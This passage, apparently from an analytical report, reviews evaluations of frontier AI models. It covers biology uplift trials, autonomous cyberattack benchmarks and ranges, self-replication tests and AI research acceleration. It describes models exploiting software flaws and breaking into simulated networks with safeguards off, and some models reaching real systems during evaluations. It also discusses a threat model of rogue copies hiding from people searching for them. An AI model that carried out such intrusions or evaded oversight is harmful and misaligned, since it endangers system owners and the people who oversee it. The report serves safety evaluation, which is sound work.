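AI developers run similar trials before releasing their models. Zhang and colleagues note that novices benefited notably from AI help in Anthropic's early trials, which helped persuade the company to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They also note that such trials have often had only eight to ten participants. In April 2026, Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. According to *RSP Evaluations*, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures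 in the virology trial, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6, and no one produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, graders judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

The number of failures did not fall steadily from one model to the next. Opus 4.5 had 5.6, fewer than its successor, Opus 4.6, so a difference of one failure may not mean much. Still, Mythos Preview scored more than twice the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, but people using it could not produce one complete protocol. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a similar pattern, with models doing better on biology questions but still struggling with a design task from start to finish.

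### Where the help is lost

A test question states the problem and often lists the possible answers. A novice with a failed experiment has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough for the model to identify, and judge whether the reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may not be able to spot a bad answer or ask a better question, as an expert can. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work, and heavy users did no better than light users on the one task where the researchers could compare them.

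The two studies also report their results on different scales, which makes the gap between them look bigger than it is. Converted to a ratio of success rates, with a baseline of 5%, the interval from Zhang and colleagues runs from about 2.4 to 5.3. This overlaps slightly with the laboratory interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effects probably differ, but by an unknown amount.

In a later analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) suggest that wrong advice explains much of the weak laboratory result. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at one task that began with a planning stage on a computer. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people with AI who reached this stage got it right, but only 12 completed the task, so most people seemed to have failed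 at the bench.

The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a workable plan. Counting only those people, the success rate at the bench was 12 out of 29 (41%) instead of 12 out of 56 (21%). If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, roughly double the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. But it shows how better advice from a model could improve practical results without improving anyone's dexterity. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly worded questions better.

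The laboratory trial is therefore better evidence about mid-2025 models than about what a novice could do with a current one. Nobody has published a trial of similar size with late-2026 models.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down or teach, such as a feel for when something is going wrong. Many specialists regard it as the main barrier to biological weapons. If they are right, exam scores are weak evidence about the danger, because people need practice to acquire tacit knowledge, however much they read.

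Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ widely in difficulty. They and their SecureBio colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure in the right order and recognize common problems takes weeks to months, they estimate, while learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to harm may not require it.

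American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and thousands of students compete each year to engineer biological systems. These figures show that ordinary people can learn the skills, but most of these students had teachers, and a lone attacker would not.

The Active Site trial provides evidence for both sides. More than half of the participants who had only the internet mastered one task that the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. But only 9 of the 153 participants completed the three core tasks, after up to 156 hours in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked. They also never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to do that, as well as get the materials and set up a laboratory, without drawing attention.

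Those who think knowledge is the main barrier see AI as removing it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the models may be giving untrained people access to specialized expertise, the lack of which has historically been one of the most important obstacles. Almost 90% of their participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Others emphasize practice, materials and intent. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis in which cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state can mostly get both and has to be deterred. A model's exam knowledge also adds less for a state, which can hire experts.

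Helping people past one barrier can increase the risk even if other barriers remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand people want to do harm, and that knowledge, practical skill and access to materials each stop nine out of ten, independently of one another. One person gets through. If AI removes the knowledge barrier completely, ten do, although each of the thousand is still unlikely to succeed. The increase would be smaller if the people stopped by one barrier tended to be stopped by the others too, and there would be none if lack of materials stopped everyone. Forecasters seem to expect the risk to rise, but by less than the uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

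No trial can measure intent, because the participants are volunteers doing safe work or writing plans they will never use. An attack requires someone with both the expertise and the wish to do harm, and such people are very rare when few people have the expertise. If AI makes the expertise common, the risk will depend more on how many people wish to do harm.

### Did any trial measure reasoning about new problems?

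None of these trials measured whether an AI system could solve a problem that was new to science. The question writers already knew the answers, and trained biologists routinely do the laboratory tasks. Almost everything was new to the novices, but many people had already solved the same problems, so a model could have learned the solutions in training.

Hong and colleagues measured participants' nonverbal reasoning, which is fairly close to what ARC-AGI was meant to test in machines. Among participants with only the internet, better reasoners were more likely to succeed at the one task with enough successes to analyze, with an odds ratio of 1.95 (interval 1.11 to 3.44). Among those with AI, the ratio was almost the same, at 1.84, although its interval of 0.94 to 3.62 included 1, which would mean no effect. If the models had been doing the participants' reasoning for them, we would expect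 good reasoners to lose some of their advantage. There was no sign of that, but the sample is too small to rule it out. In the less ambitious versions of the threat, the person can supply this skill, so the model need not have it.

The evidence on novelty comes from tests of models that did not involve human novices. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5 devised new changes to a common laboratory procedure that made it 79 times as efficient. Three months later, the leading models still scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. So a model could improve on established biological practice before models could work out a simple unfamiliar game, at least with that benchmark's official harness. But improving a well-documented procedure is a modest kind of novelty, and researchers could measure whether the improvement worked.

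OpenAI has since begun to test additional skills with two exploratory tests, which Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In the first, a model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that academics have not yet shared publicly, so it can't have seen the results. In the second, a model develops new methods in computational biology, and the accuracy and novelty of each method are graded separately. OpenAI says it runs the second test because scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of work that are hard to anticipate.

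To enable the known threats in the companies' lower thresholds, a model would only need to match existing expertise and convey it to a beginner who had the materials and could do the work. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the upper one.

Anthropic is somewhat uncertain about the second part of that judgment. In June, it had already described the same judgment as much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The laboratory trial is least reassuring about such attackers, because they can pay for equipment and experienced laboratory workers. Hong and colleagues studied only novices, so their result doesn't show how much a current model would help a trained team.

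## Controlled tests in cybersecurity

In the biology trials, a person had to carry out the model's advice, but in cybersecurity tests a model can do all the work itself and a computer can check whether the attack succeeded. Testers can therefore measure offensive skill directly, repeat a test many times and compare the results with the same model's puzzle scores.

### Three kinds of test

The simplest controlled test is the isolated challenge, also called capture-the-flag. Testers hide a piece of text (the flag) in a small system with a weakness, which the model has to find to retrieve the flag. No model could complete the expert-level challenges in the British government's test suite before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

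Other tests give the model a known flaw to turn into a working attack. Many flaws only make a program crash, and getting from a crash to control of the machine takes much more skill. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far models get with 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and several other browsers. The model receives a description of each flaw and the developer's fix, and the engine's normal protections stay on. A program checks which of 16 stages the model has reached, the last being to run code of the attacker's choice.

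Mythos Preview, which was not public, reached the last stage on 18 of the 41 flaws. Eight public models never reached it in the researchers' plain harness, though GPT-5.5 did on one flaw when run in OpenAI's own software. That software helped more at an intermediate stage, where it raised GPT-5.5's count from 13 flaws to 20. At the last stage, a better model made a much larger difference than a better harness. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have depended far more on the harness.

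*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the same browser engine, and the core of the Linux operating system. With standard protections off and two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers repeated those successful tests with the protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. Chance probably explains part of the drop, since a model that succeeds once may fail on a second try, but the standard protections evidently stopped most of these attacks.

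Some models failed because they gave up. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 flaws, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, and in the records Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw was unusable. Models also differed in how long they kept making progress. With a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

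A cyber range is a simulated company network that tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The model has to find its own way from one machine to the next, often through dozens of steps, until it controls the target.

### The AI Security Institute's networks

The Last Ones, the cyber range that the AI Security Institute was using in early 2026, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The Institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version later completed it.

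The Institute then built harder ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but the designers of Zero Energy planted none, so they didn't know in advance whether anyone could break in.

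The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in during every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. One GPT-6 Astra run did not finish because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
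|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

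The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range to last much longer. The Institute said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The error may explain some of the Astra models' success. If Sol had the same extra access, though, the error can't explain why Sol failed.

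Safeguards greatly limit what an ordinary customer can do. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an attack in the rest. A test without safeguards measures the model's ability itself, which is the right measure for judging which skills an attack requires and what could happen if someone stole the model or got around the filters.

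Twelve successes in twelve runs would not be very surprising even if the true success rate were only about 80%. A bigger limitation is that all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they show how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra can break into Zero Energy but give much less evidence about how many other hardened networks it could enter.

### Whether the attacks required anything new

A model trained on accounts of thousands of past attacks might succeed by recalling them. ExploitBench does little to prevent this, because its flaws are public and some date from 2024. ExploitGym does more, because many of its flaws have no publicly available complete attack, and an AI judge rejects any run that merely reproduces a known one. GPT-5.4 turned one ExploitGym flaw into a working attack even though the flaw became public after the model's training data ended, but it succeeded only with several protections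 off.

Models in ExploitGym also found flaws they had not been given. Mythos Preview captured the flag on 226 tasks, but on 69 of these it used a different flaw from the one specified. GPT-5.5 captured the flag on 210 tasks and used a different flaw on 90 of them. Usually the model found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the given one. In rarer cases it rejected the given flaw as useless and searched the program for another. Some of these flaws may have been in the training data, since the programs were old versions with known problems. But the models still had to recognize that a flaw was there and change their plan.

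OpenAI designed a test to rule out memory of old flaws. It used the ExploitBench format with flaws from June to August 2026, the three months before the test. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

Sol scored far lower on recent flaws than the 78.5% it got on the original ExploitBench. This is the best evidence in these tests that stored skill can fail on new problems. It suggests that much of Sol's earlier success depended on having seen similar flaws, or even the same ones. But recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, because browser makers keep adding protections. The original test also can't show how far ahead Astra was, since Astra reached the maximum score. Still, Sol scored above zero on the recent flaws, and during the same test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

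Irregular, an outside security company, tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates at four levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did no better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, so what made a challenge difficult for Irregular's staff was evidently not what limited Sol. More importantly, Sol succeeded about one time in seven at a task whose answer could not have been in its training data. A model can therefore find something new in software without being good at unfamiliar games, at least by the official measure.

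Attackers may not need anything new. In November, the National Cyber Security Centre said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Over the summer, models from four leading companies also reached real systems during security evaluations, including OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In most cases they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

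### The link with ARC-AGI-3

When Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, ARC-AGI-3 was a few weeks old and the leading public models had scored under 1% on it. Mythos Preview was stronger than those models and might have done somewhat better at the games. But Opus 4.6, one of those public models, was already completing half the steps of the network attack on average. Later, Sol could exploit most of the older browser flaws and find some unknown ones, despite its low official score on ARC-AGI-3.

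These results show that a model can have serious offensive ability without a high ARC-AGI-3 score. They are weaker evidence that it can have that ability without the skill ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test, because the official harness probably understated how much of that skill Sol had, and Sol may have used it in the attack tests.

The results from Astra suggest a link between the skills ARC-AGI-3 tests and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, at least the most difficult ones. The same change of model raised the ARC-AGI-3 score from 7.8% to 99.9% and the score on recent flaws from 5.5% to 39.0%. It also took Zero Energy from no successes to success in every completed run. A link is plausible because a player who is new to an ARC-AGI-3 game has to form hypotheses and test them. The Astra models worked in much the same way in Zero Energy. They checked their guesses by experiment and made or fixed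 whatever tools they needed, which the Institute says was new in its ranges.

But many abilities improved together between Sol and Astra, which OpenAI describes as the product of changes to pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), reinforcement learning and alignment. For example, the score for reading the sheet music of string quartets rose from 0.19 to 0.84. Comparing only Sol and Astra would give just as much reason to think that breaking into a hardened network requires reading music, because a comparison between two generations can't show which of the improved abilities the attack used.

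A cleaner experiment would be to train one model further on unfamiliar games, change nothing else, and measure whether its attacks improved. Comparing models from different developers is a rough substitute, since the models have different strengths. Opus 5 beat Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but not on the two attack benchmarks. It trailed Sol on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that Opus 5 solved 12.5% of those tasks and Sol 55.9%, though refusals may account for some of the gap.

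Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 but failed all of Irregular's Elite challenges, so its high score did not come with every offensive ability. Once a model has scored 99.9%, the benchmark also can't measure further progress. A forecaster relying on ARC-AGI-3 could not have predicted that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into Zero Energy in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed.

The most reasonable interpretation is that a model can do a lot of damage with little of the skill ARC-AGI-3 measures, and that more of this skill may help it attack targets with no obvious way in. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker because it comes from essentially one comparison between successive generations of models at one company.

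### Whether easy checking lowers the ability required

According to the ARC Prize Foundation, AI can automate a task when the model has knowledge of the field and a machine can check the answers. This suggests that models should become good at cyberattacks before they become good at unfamiliar problems in general. Early results fit this prediction.

Results in cybersecurity are unusually easy to check. The ExploitBench grader always gives the same attempt the same verdict, with no human or AI judge. Lee and Brumley point out that developers increasingly use such graders to provide reward in training, so a developer could use one to train a model to develop attacks. In the September article, Martin quotes David Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre, who cites a security researcher's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems". An attacker usually finds out whether an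 attempt worked without having to persuade anyone.

But ARC-AGI-3 is just as easy to check, because a computer can tell whether the player has won and count the moves. Ease of checking therefore can't by itself explain why attacks came first. Knowledge is a better explanation, since people have written a huge amount about software flaws and nothing about games that the Foundation had kept private.

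Developers may not have had to train models specifically for attacks. The AI Security Institute thinks offensive skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The two accounts are compatible if the improvement in programming itself came from practice with automatic checks. Reading and repairing code is good preparation for finding its flaws.

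Sol's results allow a slightly more direct test of whether frequent checks let a model manage with less general ability. Sol did well in ExploitBench, where a model can submit its work to the grader as often as it likes and learn which stages it has reached. An intruder in a company network gets no such feedback. The final success is easy to recognize, but for hours beforehand the intruder has to judge which of many leads is worth following. Sol never succeeded at this in Zero Energy. Both results are what we would expect if frequent checks do help in this way.

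Zero Energy is also longer and harder than the browser tasks, so the lack of feedback may not be why Sol failed. Sol can complete some long operations. In Irregular's tests of complete attacks, which require planning and recovery from mistakes, it succeeded 27% of the time on average, compared with 59% for Astra.

### What tests without defenders leave out

Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had anyone trying to stop the intruder, though Zero Energy has much stronger built-in security. The Institute reported that The Last Ones had no active defenders, no tools to detect intruders, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. It said that it therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

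A security team would hinder slow attackers most. Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that the team has a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour and removes the intruder at once. An attack of 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would then go unnoticed about 11% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the figure would be about 45%, and for its fastest run about 76%. Greater speed can therefore partly make up for a lack of stealth. At $168 an attempt, an attacker could also afford many failed attempts, if being caught had no other consequences.

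The calculation assumes that the intruder behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A model that knew it had to stay hidden might move more slowly and succeed less often, or it might be good at hiding. Some of Irregular's isolated challenges test avoiding detection. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, so at most two of the detection challenges went unsolved. But solving a small, fixed challenge once is much easier than staying hidden for days from people who are looking for an intruder.

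The tests may also understate what an attacker could do with these models. The Institute found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, and expected further gains with a higher limit. Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per flaw and no specialized security tools, whereas a criminal group could use several models and keep trying. No model succeeded on more than 157 flaws in two hours, but all the models together, including the longer runs, succeeded on 239.

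These tests are also limited in what they can show about the need for efficient learning, because no defenders changed the networks while the models were working. Sol could attack fixed targets despite its low puzzle score, but the weakness behind that score might handicap it against a team that isolates machines, changes passwords and plants false leads. In April, the Institute said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Comparing Sol and Opus 5 on such a range would be especially informative, because Opus 5 is better at the games and Sol is better at the attacks.

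## Controlled tests of long autonomous work: replication and AI research

The fastest break-in at Zero Energy took a little over five hours. A system outside its developer's control would have to keep itself running for months, and research projects often last weeks or longer. Testers can rarely watch a model for that long, so they test the parts of replication one at a time. For research, they mostly measure how large a task a model can finish alone.

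### Replication, one part at a time

The AI Security Institute published its replication tests, RepliBench, in April 2025. Their 20 families of tasks cover the four abilities into which the Institute divides replication, from obtaining resources to keeping copies running. The Institute tested five leading models of the time and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself, though the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 families, and 9 in their hardest versions.

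A model passed a family if it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts meets it (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). It is a sensible way to measure danger for steps that are easy to repeat, such as renting a computer, but it is much less informative for steps where one failure would alert somebody.

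The models could rent computing power from commercial providers and obtain weights that only simple security protected. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. Identity checks are an outside barrier. Better reasoning doesn't give a system identity documents, though a human accomplice could get it past the checks without making it any more capable. The trouble with lasting copies looks more like unreliable execution, since keeping software running is routine work for a system administrator. The Institute did not list missing specialist knowledge among the main obstacles. Weak reasoning about unfamiliar problems may have contributed, because installations fail in unexpected ways, but the tests couldn't separate that weakness from carelessness.

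By December 2025, two leading models had success rates above 60% on the Institute's replication tests, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Models could therefore do most of the component tasks months before they could win the ARC-AGI-3 games, at least with the official harness. But the Institute thought a real attempt at replication was unlikely to succeed, and it had not seen any model try to replicate unprompted.

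Models have since become much better at one of the components, getting past security. A system that can break into Zero Energy can presumably get past more than simple security. But neither RepliBench nor the network tests show whether copies could survive for months while people searched for them, as well-hidden copies do in METR's threat model of rogue replication.

### How METR measures a time horizon

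AI research is harder to divide into parts, so METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR first has skilled people do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. A curve of this kind has the form

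chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the model completes 80% of the tasks that take a person 6.75 hours and 10% of those that take 243 hours. So a model can still be useful on tasks longer than its horizon. The horizon refers to human working time, and a model may finish a day of human work in minutes.

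The first set of tasks in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work, and all involved software or research. Time horizons on those tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and at the old rate it would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026.

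Long horizons are difficult to estimate. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set took people eight hours or more (METR (2026)). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on this set, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes that the interval is wide because METR had often guessed the human times for long tasks instead of measuring them, and because the best models were close to saturating the whole set (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

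Even at the bottom of that interval, Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person half a day, although it scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. A high ARC-AGI-3 score was evidently not required for long software tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Recovering from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer.

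### Work without an answer key

Research also includes decisions that no program can check. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving at work that is hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

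AI agents can outperform experienced researchers when someone has already decided what to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

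This is strong evidence that models can do more than carry out other people's ideas, since devising better methods is a large part of what researchers do. However, people chose the problems. They picked well-understood failures that could be measured numerically, so an agent could find out whether a method worked by trying it.

The TASTE test removes that possibility. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) showed models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better, without any experiment to settle the question. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

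With only 92 pairs, these scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. The best of several models scored 60%. Random guessing would score at least that about one time in 25 for a single model, and more often for the best of several. Similarly, a score somewhat below 50% doesn't show that a model does worse than chance. The gap between 60% and the estimate for people is larger and harder to explain by luck. But the labels record what experts preferred, and nobody has checked whether the preferred proposals led to better research, so a model that disagreed with the experts could occasionally be right.

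How much this weakness slows research depends on how much time and computing power each experiment takes. If one idea in twenty works and a trial takes an hour on a few chips, a company can let agents try all twenty and doesn't need anyone who can pick out the promising ones. If each trial uses a large part of the company's computing power for a month, it can run only one or two, and choosing badly wastes a month or two. Chen and colleagues used small open models, so their experiments are close to the first case.

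Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which includes analyzing data centers and writing research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. Graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average score of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 an average 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

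A model that falls short of an employee's standard can still be very useful, because an employee can correct a draft that is 80% right. The shortfall matters more if nobody checks the work. The models in Hong's study also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for a system that has to decide when its research is finished.

AI companies' internal data also show a large gap between tests and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how models perform inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the horizons estimated from general benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam puts the internal horizons for September at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

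These ratios probably overstate the gap in ability. METR did not measure the longer horizons directly; Naam took them from an extrapolation that converts general benchmark scores into time horizons. Some of the tasks that staff give a model may also be impossible. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect system could not succeed more than 80% of the time, and its measured horizon at 80% would be close to zero. Naam considers this objection and another, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Still, researchers' everyday tasks often have missing context and unclear goals, which are less common in METR's tasks.

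### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Tests like these measure what a model can do, but how much faster a company's research is going can only be measured from its own records. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied such records at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

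METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index that Epoch AI publishes.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
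| Growth in AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The lowest figures would mean that little has changed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's older models too low, which would make the later growth look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Models that only Anthropic's staff can use also affect the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving their successors.

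METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether a conclusion depended on them. The assessment adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain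 how to combine it. The public must therefore rely partly on METR's judgment, although METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In its published August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version gave a central estimate just under two, and that Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low but allowed that the true factor might exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the unpublished report. Anthropic has since declared its threshold for automated research met,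 because of the progress it expects.

### Anthropic's figures on code and research

Anthropic's published figures about its own work are more dramatic and harder to interpret. According to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review this work instead of writing each line.

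More code isn't the same as faster research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what a rise in code output implies when other work is the bottleneck. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day on code and half on other work, such as deciding what to build, and that each hour of other work requires a fixed amount of code. If AI made coding instant, the engineer could spend the whole day on other work and would need twice as much code, so faster coding tools could at most double the engineer's code output.

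By this reasoning, a 45-fold rise would be possible only if the other work had taken about 2% of the day, which is hard to believe. So either AI has sped up the other work too, or engineers now produce far more code for each decision. Much of the extra code may go into failed experiments, or into tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. Kwa uses this kind of model to infer a plausible speed-up for researchers, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

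Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. This figure comes closer to measuring who does the thinking. But it relies on ratings by Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI found that models tend to prefer their own work to better work by people. If the raters have that bias, the 26% estimate may be too high. The rise since February is harder to attribute to bias, unless the bias also grew.

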